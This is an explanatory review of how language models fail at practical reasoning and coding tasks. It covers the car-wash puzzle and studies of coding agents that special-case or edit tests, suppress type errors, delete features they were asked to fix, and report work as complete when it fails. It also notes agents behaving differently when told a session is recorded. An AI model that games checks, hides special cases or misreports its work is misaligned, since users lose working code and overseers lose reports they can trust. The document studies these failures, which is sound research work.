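STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result) is a method for answering job interview questions, and Jo had the model work through the four headings in order. The facts about the car included its location, which was the driveway. Since 70% of the answers given with those facts were still wrong, uncertainty about where the car was can't explain most of the failures.

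Jo attributes the improvement to the "Task" heading. In all 17 correct STAR answers, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong ones, it described the task as something the person had to do. Once the text says that the car has to be at the car wash, the model can use that when it writes the next line. But the pattern doesn't prove that the wording of the task caused the answer, because a model that was already likely to answer "drive" may also be more likely to mention the car.

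Jo tested only a question to which "drive" is the right answer, so STAR might have made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues checked for this problem by trying three similar instructions on their pairs, including one to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction gave a statistically reliable improvement, of four points. However, their format put the answer on the first line, so the models had little room for visible reasoning before answering.

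### Why STAR failed in a longer prompt

In the March follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials with the short STAR prompt, and then in all 100 further trials. Jo had built an interview coaching product, InterviewMate, whose system prompt of more than 60 lines also contained the four STAR headings. With that prompt, the model gave no correct answers with one user profile and six out of 20 with another.

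The longer prompt included instructions to "Lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to 30–60 words. Jo concludes that such instructions made the model answer before reasoning. In one trial outside the main experiment, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through STAR, identified that the car had to be at the car wash, and finally recommended driving. JSON formats that put the answer before the reasoning carry the same risk.

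That trial shows that answering first can do harm, but it doesn't explain the main result. In the condition with no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. If answering too soon were the only problem, some of the reasoning that followed should have mentioned it. The word limit may have left no room for the four steps, or the instruction to act as a job candidate may have drawn the model away from the practical problem. Jo didn't test these instructions separately. Changing only the order of answer and reasoning in the long prompt would be a much better test of the effect of answering first.

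The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it can't show how much of the perfect score was due to STAR.

### Do the models know that the car has to be there?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the question wrong without a system prompt, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. The model then corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo's follow-up question reveals the problem, but the model could evidently use the fact that the car has to be at the car wash once prompted.

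Wu, Xue and colleagues studied this gap on a larger scale in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that invite a calculation. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not produce a plan that ignored it. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, passed 54.8% of the time. The researchers kept questions that had already made a strong model fail, so this rate doesn't describe everyday use. Models did worse when requests contained more irrelevant numbers.

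Some answers mentioned the problem and then went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases, more often than it passed. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact alone, without the surrounding task. Every model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly.

The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. Their evidence is limited because they repeated only the questions on which the model had already noticed the problem. The result provides little evidence about answers that never mentioned the problem, which are closer to a plain "walk".

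The learned association is the best-supported explanation, and it causes the most errors when a model fails to infer what the errand requires. Answering too early probably also contributes on some prompts.

The answer "walk" takes the final question literally, but it doesn't fit the whole message, because the user also wrote that they wanted to wash the car, and the car has to be at the car wash for that. The mistake is therefore closer to a failure of reasoning than to excessive literalness.

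### A test that has become famous

Newer models often answer correctly. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose "drive" and Grok 4.3 chose "walk" in *I need to wash my car*, an undated poll on Opper's website. In another undated Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models favoured walking and 12 favoured driving.

A correct answer now means less than it did in February 2026, because the question may appear in a model's training data or search results. Claude Fable 5 called the question a "fun little logic trap", which could mean that it had been trained on the question or that it recognised the style of puzzle. The evidence is clearer for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web. In a further poll by Opper, it cited pages about the car wash test to support its answer.

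Memorisation is less likely to spoil a test that pairs the car wash question with a similar one whose answer is to walk. A model that has memorised "drive" will also recommend driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. GPT-5.5 avoided that mistake unprompted, adding that walking would make sense if the user only needed to check prices or buy supplies.

Li and colleagues tested the models available in July 2026 on their pairs, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says this model "uses context to fill in routine gaps" and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If so, it should do better than GPT-5.4, which chose correctly less than half the time when something had to be at the destination.

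## Coding agents that pass tests without solving the problem

Programmers rely on tests because reading a program rarely shows whether it is correct. A *specification* describes what the program should do with every input it might receive, but tests cover only a few of those inputs, so a program can pass them all without meeting the specification. Coding agents sometimes write such programs, and they sometimes change the tests instead of fixing the program.

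### How a wrong program passes

A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. In the programming language Python, this function applies the rule:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A programmer might test it on four years. Each `assert` line reports a failure if the statement after it is false:

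```python
assert is_leap_year(2024)
assert is_leap_year(2000)
assert not is_leap_year(2023)
assert not is_leap_year(1900)
```

The following function passes the same four tests:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)
```

A leap-year function that recognises only the leap years in its tests gives the wrong answer for any untested leap year, such as 2028. This is *special-casing*, which means writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. An agent may also write a sound general solution and then add an exception for the one test that the solution fails.

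An agent that can edit files can also change a test to expect whatever the program returns, or delete the test. If it writes the tests itself, it can write one that cannot fail, for instance by calling the function without checking the answer. A related shortcut is to silence a warning without fixing its cause.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests for coding tasks so that they contradict the specification. A correct program then fails at least one test, so any agent that passes them all must have violated the specification. On ordinary tasks, researchers have to judge case by case whether an agent that passed the tests solved the problem.

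The tasks came from two established benchmarks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard, self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench supplied 349 tasks from real open-source projects, where a repair can involve several files. A language model then altered the tests for each task in two ways. The *one-off* version changes the expected answer in a single test, so a function which should return 4 has to return 5. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the same call has to return both 4 and 5.

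For SWE-bench, the researchers dropped any task where either the official fix or the unfixed program passed the altered tests. They did not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no official solutions.

The agents could see the tests but were instructed not to change them. After a failed attempt, an agent learned which tests had failed and could try again, up to ten times.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench problems (2.9%). Part of the gap between the benchmarks may come from the working environment, because the SWE-bench agents could run commands and edit files, while the LiveCodeBench models only submitted a function. Most models broke the specification more often when they had the fuller tools. Difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap, because SWE-bench agents passed the impossible version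 of a task more often when the original was easy.

The methods varied by company. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, against instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. When one test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 satisfied another pair of contradictory requirements by counting how many times the tests had called its function and giving a different answer the second time.

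### Four wordings of one request

Zhong and colleagues also tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. All four prohibited changes to the tests.

| Prompt | What else it told the model |
|---|---|
| A (loosest) | Follow the specification and pass all tests |
| B | Follow the specification |
| C | Follow the specification, look for faulty tests and explain what is wrong with them, because a correct program matters more than passing them |
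| D (strictest) | Follow the specification, look for faulty tests, stop and explain if there are any, and do not shape the code to pass them |

Stricter wording cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%. This improvement did not significantly change how many of the original, solvable problems the models solved. The main LiveCodeBench results, including the 2.9%, come from prompt D, and the main SWE-bench results come from an adapted version of it.

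GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the problems with either prompt A or prompt B, although B doesn't include an instruction to pass the tests. The phrase "pass all tests" therefore can't be the main cause of the high pass rates. The rates fell only when the prompt included instructions for handling a faulty test, and o3 still passed 33% with prompt D.

How literal the behaviour is depends on the prompt. No program can satisfy both halves of prompt A, so a model that chooses the tests over the specification has still followed part of its instructions. The same choice violates the only positive instruction in prompt B, and it disobeys prompt D outright.

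Wording had less influence on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Replacing the strict prompt with one similar to B raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

### Letting the agent stop and ask

In the main experiment, an agent that correctly left the faulty test failing was told that its submission had failed and had to continue. The researchers also tried letting an agent that found an error in the task submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run at once.

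With this option, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the OpenAI models' original rate therefore came from a set-up that kept rejecting the honest answer. A human programmer given such a task would tell somebody that the test was wrong.

Restricting access to the tests also helped. When the agents couldn't see the tests, they almost never passed the impossible versions, but they solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still read the expected answers and write special cases for them.

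### Are impossible tasks a fair test?

In ordinary work, most tests are right, and when a test disagrees with a written description, the description is often out of date. An agent that follows the tests will usually do well. ImpossibleBench contains only tasks where this policy fails, so its rates don't measure how often an agent's everyday work is faulty. If one task in 200 had a wrong test, an agent that followed such tests 76% of the time would do so on about four tasks in 1,000.

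The objection is weaker against prompts C and D, which tell the model that a correct program comes first. It also doesn't cover what the researchers found on the original, solvable tasks. They used a language model to search the transcripts for cheating, then read some of the ones it flagged. Most of the transcripts they read did contain edited tests or special cases.

Benchmarks can also contain faulty tests that nobody planted. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested three Claude models, using some unaltered LiveCodeBench problems as a control. One of these problems had a visible test that contradicted its description, and in three runs the agent fitted its code to the test.

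### Results from 2026

Anthropic runs its own set of impossible coding tasks, once with no extra instruction and once with an instruction against gaming the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it gave to a limited group of partners in April, reports lower rates than for any earlier Claude model in both versions. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives the figures:

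| Model | No extra instruction | Instruction against gaming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The instruction reduced Mythos Preview's violations by nearly half but Opus 4.6's by only a sixth. Mythos Preview, the newer model, therefore has a larger advantage when the user says what is not acceptable. These rates cannot be compared with ImpossibleBench's because the tasks differ.

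In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the new model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. That finding comes from a broad audit of the model's behaviour, which covered many possible faults besides gaming tests.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) compared agents from different companies on five agent benchmarks made up of ordinary tasks, and counted the passes that showed evidence of deliberate exploitation. The rate generally rose with successive model releases until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. The researchers had not standardised access to the internet or a project's history, where an agent might find the official answer, so unequal access may explain some of the differences.

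Some newer models still pass tests by writing special cases. Ghosh gave Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, with up to three submissions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 (43%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed five of 90 (6%), and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed two of 60 (3%). Every pass came from a special case. No model passed a conflicting problem, where one special case isn't enough. Haiku is the smallest model and Opus the largest, so the rate doesn't simply rise or fall with capability.

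Adding one sentence to the system prompt had a large effect here too. Sonnet 5.5 passed 22 of 60 of these problems with the ordinary prompt, and one when the prompt also told it not to special-case tests. It solved the unaltered problems equally often with either prompt.

### Twenty easy tasks with one bad test

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 much simpler tasks, such as converting temperatures or recognising palindromes. Each task had four correct tests and one that contradicted the description, such as a test that expected 100°C to be 210°F. The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

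Each model worked on every task under six conditions, some of which mentioned earlier failures, a threat of shutdown or a human auditor. This table counts the runs in which an agent edited the test file or wrote code that passed the bad test:

| Model | Violations in 120 runs | Violations that the agent clearly explained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 23 |
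| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

The two Claude models told the user about the bad test in 238 of their 240 runs. Sonnet 5.5 had no violations here, even though it special-cased 43% of Ghosh's problems. One possible reason is that the tasks here were far easier, which makes it more obvious that the test is at fault. Ozer and Nti's agents also finished by submitting a report, where they could mention the problem, while a failed submission in Ghosh's experiment led only to another attempt. The report may have reduced violations, as the stop-and-ask option did in ImpossibleBench, but neither Ghosh nor Ozer and Nti varied the report on its own. A violation rate of zero on one set of impossible tasks doesn't carry over to another.

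Ozer and Nti then added a short passage to the instructions stating that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, that the agent should leave such a test failing, and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. All seven models then completed 280 runs without a violation. Because the three statements were added together, the experiment doesn't show which of them the models needed. This hardly matters to someone writing instructions, since all three fit in two sentences.

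### What the agent tells the user

A special case does less harm if the user knows about it. Kimi K3 broke the specification as often as Qwen3.7-Plus, but in 70 of 83 cases it clearly explained the conflict with the test, so the user could correct the test and remove the special case. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained the conflict clearly, and its reports tended to state, correctly, that all tests passed.

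In other reports, agents mentioned the exception without admitting that it was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, made its temperature converter return 210°F for 100°C and then described this as preserving the tests' "calibration expectation", so a hurried reader could easily mistake the error for a feature.

When Ghosh asked each Claude model in a final turn to report what it had changed and anything the user should know, the model named the special case in all 55 runs that had one. While working, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it in any of 52 such runs, mostly because they wrote hardly any text that a user would see.

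### Tests in ordinary projects

Violations are harder to count in studies of everyday programming, because researchers haven't planted a fault. These studies instead examine whether agents write weak tests, and the results are mixed.

Many programs depend on something slow or unpredictable, such as a bank's payment service. A test can replace that service with a *mock*, a stand-in that might, for example, approve every payment. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that relies on a mock shows only that the program works with the mock. It will keep passing even if the real payment service changes its rules.

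Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 GitHub projects. Agents wrote or helped to write 48,563 of those commits. Of the agents' commits, 23% added or changed test files, compared with 13% of the rest. Among the commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

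The researchers counted a commit if it introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "fake" or "stub". They checked 100 of these commits by hand and found that 94 added mocks. But the count doesn't separate useful mocks from excessive ones. A commit that adds many new tests is also more likely to include a mock than one that corrects a single line, so the kind of work people give agents could explain part of the gap. The figures are a reason to look at agents' mocks, but they don't establish that agents are avoiding real tests.

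A *vacuous* test passes even when the code does nothing. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and asked three coding agents to write new ones. To measure how common vacuous tests were, they replaced every function body with a stub that does no work and counted the tests that still passed.

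| Author of the tests | Vacuous tests | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.1% | 72.4% |
| Human programmers | 10.7% | 62.5% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 12.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 13.5% | 81.8% |

On average, the agents' rate of vacuous tests was half a percentage point below the human rate, well within the margin of error. The agents' tests also caught more of the small bugs the researchers planted, although Claude Code did this partly by writing a great many tests. Pasternak and colleagues therefore found no evidence that agents fill projects with vacuous tests more than people do.

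The results were less reassuring in a closer analysis of Codex, where 75 of 675 runs (11.1%) ended with tests that accepted behaviour they should have flagged. In some of these runs, the agent had recognised a fault in the program and written a test that expected the faulty result. In others, it had weakened a check so much that the check proved nothing. The task encourages this to some extent, because tests written for an existing program have to pass on that program even if it has bugs. An agent that finds a bug should report it, but writing a test that expects the current behaviour is an easier way to get a passing test.

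In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) looked for tampering more directly. Four coding agents added features to small web applications over 504 valid steps and changed test files in 445 of them, as the task required. Dhuri searched the changes for removed checks, markers that make the testing program skip a test, and cases where the agent's version of the tests passed but the original tests failed.

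No agent added a skip marker, and no agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. The search flagged 45 steps in which agents removed a total of 101 lines containing checks. Some removals may be legitimate, since new features can make an old check obsolete. However, the agents had little reason to cheat because the tasks were well within their ability. Without any extra rules, they passed an average of 98.2% of the hidden tests.

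In the same experiment, one agent's program failed even though the agent's own tests passed and nobody had tampered with anything. Some runs included a file of project rules. One rule required a unique key on any request that a user might send twice, such as a payment, so that the program would carry it out only once. Another required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex applied the key to requests that the task had never mentioned and included it in its tests. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, but the program failed more than half of the hidden tests.

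Dhuri accepts that this reading is defensible from the text of the file, but it conflicts with another line there, an instruction to implement exactly what the task asks. The other three agents gave the task precedence. This is a better example of a literal-interpretation error than most special-casing, because Codex seems to have followed the rules as it understood them.

### Literal reading or a habit from training?

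An agent that special-cases a test may be treating "pass the tests" as the whole request, as a very literal reader would. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have made it more likely to satisfy any check it can see, however the user words the request. Training on countable instructions had a similar effect when it taught a model to answer "config". Both explanations predict the same program, so distinguishing them requires evidence about what changes the agent's behaviour.

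GPT-5 and o3 kept exploiting the tests even without the words "pass all tests" in the prompt, as the results for prompts A and B showed. If they had only been following those words literally, they should have stopped. They should also have been unaware of any conflict. Ozer and Nti had two language models examine the agents' reasoning in the 467 runs with a violation, and both judged that the agent had recognised the conflict in 97% of them. In about a third, the agent called its own approach a hack or cheating.

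An agent can recognise the conflict and still sincerely choose to follow the tests. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that the tests were "the source of truth" because it was not allowed to modify them. This inference about what the user wanted was mistaken, but it had some logic to it. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included the sentence "I wonder if the grader would catch it", which is harder to defend.

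Ghosh's experiment is a cleaner test of whether the model misread the request. Adding the sentence "This session is recorded." to the system prompt cut Sonnet 5.5's passes on the 60 impossible problems from 22 to 6. The sentence gives no information about what the programmer wants, so it should make no difference to a model that has misread the request. It might make a model more careful, but it is hard to see how care alone would correct a misreading.

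By contrast, the success of clear instructions doesn't help decide between the explanations. A literal reader would obey "do not special-case tests", and so would a model with a trained habit, if the instruction was strong enough to override the habit.

Agents probably don't special-case tests only as a last resort. In 16 of Ghosh's 55 cases, the agent put the special case into its first version of the program, before running any tests. Failure can still make special-casing more likely. When Ozer and Nti told agents that they had failed several times, violations by GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 68% to 86%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

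Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning found that the model deleted failing tests instead of fixing the fault. In at least a few cases, it also used narrow points of wording to argue its way around an explicit constraint. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during various unwanted actions and regularly found patterns associated with breaking rules, even where its written reasoning gave no sign of this. A model can therefore use a literal reading as an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

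Some experiments use instructions that rule out a literal reading as the explanation for passing a test without solving the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments whose instructions forbid special-casing and changing tests. They also tell an agent that can't complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why, so an agent that passes the faulty test has disobeyed its instructions.

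On balance, the evidence suggests that models have a learned tendency to satisfy the check, and that unclear wording lets them act on it. The link to training remains an inference, because Zhong, Ghosh, and Ozer and Nti all tested finished models. A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same coding tasks, scoring one copy on tests it can read and the other on hidden tests. Both copies would then get prompt B and a faulty test. If the copy trained on visible tests wrote many more special cases, training would have to be the cause, since the wording would be identical.

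## Coding agents that silence errors or avoid removing code

Before running any tests, most programmers see faults reported by tools that read the code without running it. A *compiler* translates a program into a form the computer can run and reports anything it can't translate. A *type checker* flags values of the wrong kind, such as text where the program needs a number. A *linter* flags patterns that often cause trouble, such as unused variables, and breaches of a project's own rules.

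An agent asked to "fix the errors" can repair the code or *suppress* the errors, which means telling a tool to stop reporting them without changing what caused them. The examples here are from TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking.

| Method | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ignore comment, such as `// @ts-ignore` | The tool skips the next line |
| Catch-all type, `any` | The type checker accepts almost any use of the value |
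| Empty exception handler | The program catches an error while running and does nothing about it |
| Disabled rule | The tool stops making that check in a file or a whole project |
| Removed feature | The code that caused the report no longer exists |

### From a hidden error to a wrong bill

Suppose an online shop stores its prices as text, and this function is meant to add them up:

```typescript
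function total(prices: string[]): number {
  let sum = 0;
  for (const price of prices) {
    sum = sum + price;
  }
  return sum;
}
```

The type checker reports an error on the fourth line because that line puts text into a variable that should hold a number. Writing `Number(price)` fixes the error by converting the text first. If an agent instead puts `// @ts-ignore` above the line, the error message disappears and the program runs.

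In JavaScript, a plus sign between a number and a piece of text joins them together. For two items priced at 5 and 10, the function returns the text "0510". A later step that adds 20% tax by multiplying by 1.2 converts this text to a number, so the customer is billed 612 instead of 18. No error message appears. Writing `price as any` would have the same result.

A test with two prices would catch this mistake, but tests often miss errors that a program catches and ignores while running. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that no test covered 81% of the lines that agents had added inside error-handling blocks in Python. The figure for Java was 86%, based on only 43 lines.

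### What developers have reported

In April 2025, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that its agent had installed the linter ESLint in a working prototype, then kept changing code and rerunning the linter without stopping to ask for directions. By the end, according to the forum post, *ESLint Luring Cursor Off Track*, most of the tests were failing and "big chunks of important functionality" were gone.

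The developer blog BeyondIT published some of the code from its trial of Cursor. The agent had cast the program's database connection `as any`, which turned off type checking for every query. Later, while converting 500 lines of old JavaScript, it put `// @ts-ignore` on a difficult function and carried on. The post is undated and covers only a few tasks, but the published line of code is better evidence than a description.

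A widely discussed April 2026 complaint on Claude Code's issue tracker is harder to interpret. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) quotes the agent as saying, after users corrected it, that it was trying to "dodge a code generator issue instead of fixing it". This is a model's explanation after the fact, and a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had also written the complaint, from its own session logs.

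Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains that Anthropic later traced the wave of complaints about Claude Code to three faults in the software around the model. One bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful. An agent that has lost track of why it was editing a file may well take shortcuts, regardless of how it interprets the request.

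An ignore comment in a file doesn't prove that an agent chose to add it. In *Latest version adds ignores on save*, a user of a 2025 version of Cursor reported that the editor added one whenever he saved a file with an unused variable. He didn't mention the agent.

hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a small experiment that Jamie Twiss ran for IEEE Spectrum. He gave several models a program that failed because it referred to a column missing from its data. No change to the code could supply the column, so the useful response was to point out that it was missing. AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026) reports that GPT-4 responded well in all ten trials and GPT-4.1 in nine, while GPT-5 always produced plausible code that gave wrong results. But the experiment used a single task, and the prompt asked for a fix without an explanation, which discouraged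 the models from mentioning the missing column.

### Do agents suppress errors more than people do?

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of agents and people. It examines pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a project) that involved TypeScript's types. Agents added the catch-all type `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request across 545 pull requests, while people added it an average of 0.24 times across 269. Agents also used other features that bypass type checks more than people did.

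The ninefold difference may partly reflect longer contributions by the agents, because the study counted per pull request and not per line. The agents may also have had different kinds of work. GitHub Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added, so not all agents share the habit. The study didn't count ignore comments.

LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that the software analytics company GitClear examined 623 million code changes and found that what it calls error masking rose 47% between its base year and 2026. This is indirect evidence about coding agents, because the measure includes every block that catches an error, even if the block handles it properly, and AI assisted with only about a quarter of the commits.

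Neither study compares how agents and human programmers use ignore comments or disable rules in similar work. It is therefore unknown how often agents suppress errors, or whether they do so more than people.

### Deleting the feature that broke the rule

The evidence is much better for agents that clear a fault by deleting the feature containing it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted faults in 25 pull requests to open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature that broke one of the project's rules, for example by making the code for stored data depend on the code for web pages. The agents had to review the changes, "fix any problems" that the pull request introduced, and keep their own edits minimal.

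Each model worked on every pull request five times, making 125 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 removed the feature in 44 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 31 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13. Fable would have scored 80% if runs were graded only on whether the fault was gone, but it repaired the fault and kept the feature in just 45% of runs.

Wynter then gave the agents a list of faults from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, to fix. In the last condition, the checker also reported any new file the agent had deleted.

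| Model | Removed, no checker | Removed, list of faults | Removed, list and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

With both kinds of feedback, the share of runs with a working repair rose to 69% for Haiku, 90% for Sonnet and 93% for Fable. Wynter's company sells the checker, so there is reason for caution about these gains. That concern applies less to the removals in the first column, because they happened without the checker and a separate program counted them.

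The deletion check also had a gap, because it looked only for missing or emptied files. In eight runs, an agent kept the file but deleted the data-checking code that broke the rule. This satisfied both the rule and the deletion check, but the program no longer checked the data.

Removing the feature fits the definition of a literal-interpretation error quite well. The wording allows the deletion, since a deleted feature has no problems, but somebody had just written the feature and proposed adding it, which is good evidence that they wanted it. A human reviewer sometimes rejects a feature that breaks a project's rules, but would normally tell its author instead of deleting it in a commit labelled as a fix. Wynter scored the final code, not what the agents told the user about it.

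Five other pull requests contained no planted fault. Fable still removed the feature in five of its 25 runs on these and edited the code in the other 20. Wynter suggests that the agents took the request as a sign that problems existed. People draw the same kind of inference from each other's requests, but it was wrong here. Excessive literalness can't explain the changes, since a literal reader who finds no problems has nothing to fix.

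Haiku made the opposite mistake on one pull request, where four calls to a function lacked a newly required argument. The checker listed only one of the calls, and Haiku's instructions were to fix the checker's findings. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, though it had fixed all four in every run without the list.

### When suppression is right

Some reports from code-checking tools are false positives. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) describes a Java project in which the checking tool SonarQube reported that a field was unused and advised deleting it. An add-on called Lombok used the field to generate further code when the program was built, so deleting it would have broken the program. The makers of SonarQube later changed the rule to allow for this.

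CodeCureAgent decides whether a warning is justified before it changes anything:

1. One agent reads the code and the tool's documentation. It answers three questions: whether the rule really applies, whether the developer may have broken it on purpose, and whether a repair would break something else.
2. It gives a verdict with its reasons.
3. A second agent repairs the code if the warning is justified. Otherwise it adds a comment that suppresses the warning, preferably on that line alone, because suppressing a rule for a whole class could hide future faults.
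4. The system builds the program, checks that the warning has gone and no new one has appeared, and runs the tests.

The researchers ran it on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. It classified 304 of the warnings as false positives. One of the researchers checked 100 of these verdicts by hand, and 81 were right. Of 191 verdicts that a warning was justified, 186 were right.

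Nineteen of the 100 suppressions hid a warning that should have been fixed. The automatic checks in the last step can't catch this, because an ignore comment always removes the warning and never changes what the program does. The checks passed 303 of the 304 suppressions. A person can find the bad suppressions by reading the written reasons.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system that adds type checking to old JavaScript programs without changing how they run. After each edit, the system compares the program with the original and alerts the agent to any difference. If the agent can't fix an error without changing how the program runs, it adds an ignore comment. In the comment, it either flags a real bug for a person to review or explains why unusual but working code is valid.

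In two company projects, AgenticTyper dealt with 633 type errors in 20 minutes, a job that had taken an experienced developer a full day. To do this it used 409 ignore comments, 26 of which Pohle judged avoidable. In some of those 26 cases, the agent had suppressed an error everywhere it appeared instead of at its source. Many of the underlying faults are still in the code, marked with ignore comments, although Pohle writes that the system "resolves" all 633 errors.

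The `// @ts-ignore` in the shop example and AgenticTyper's comments both stop the type checker from reporting an error, but a reader can learn only from AgenticTyper's comments that a fault exists and why it is still there.

Some linters restrict comments that suppress errors. typescript-eslint's *ban-ts-comment* reports `@ts-ignore` by default but permits `@ts-expect-error` if a description follows it. According to Biome's *noTsIgnore*, `@ts-expect-error` raises an error once the fault it suppresses is gone, so nobody leaves it in the code by accident. thai-lint's *Lazy Ignores Linter*, designed with AI assistants in mind, requires a recorded justification for every suppression.

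An agent can satisfy these rules with a meaningless reason, since typescript-eslint requires a description of only three characters by default. The programmer Dan Abramov describes an older version of the problem at Facebook, where one rule forbade people to suppress certain other rules. A determined programmer could suppress that rule too, so Abramov concludes that enforcement depends on what gets through code review.

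### Code that should have gone

In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that agents delete too little in ordinary repairs, although the widely noticed cases of agents deleting features, databases or files suggest the opposite. They compared patches (sets of edits) by five models with the patches that human developers had written for the same SWE-bench tasks.

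Their main measure is *deletion recall*, the share of the lines removed by the developer that the model also removed:

*R* = |*G* ∩ *M*| / |*G*|,

where *G* is the set of lines the developer deleted and *M* is the set the model deleted. If the developer deleted four lines and the model deleted three of those, *R* is 75%. On 197 tasks that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65.2% for Kimi-K2 to 71.7% for Claude Opus 4.5.

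The models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines the developer deleted, but removed the exact line only 44.6–51.6% of the time. These percentages are lower than the recall figures because they weight every line equally, while recall weights every task equally.

Suppose a program converts all user names to lower case, and a customer complains that this spoils one kind of name. A developer might delete the line that does this, but a model often keeps it and adds a condition that skips it for that kind of name. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this *Guard-and-Go*. They used a language model to sort the patches, and it found this pattern in 494 of the 1,703 that passed the tests (29.0%).

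Keeping the line isn't necessarily wrong, because there may be more than one good repair. But it leaves the next programmer with two paths through the code and no indication of whether both are needed. About 61% of the passing Guard-and-Go patches were also longer than the developer's patch.

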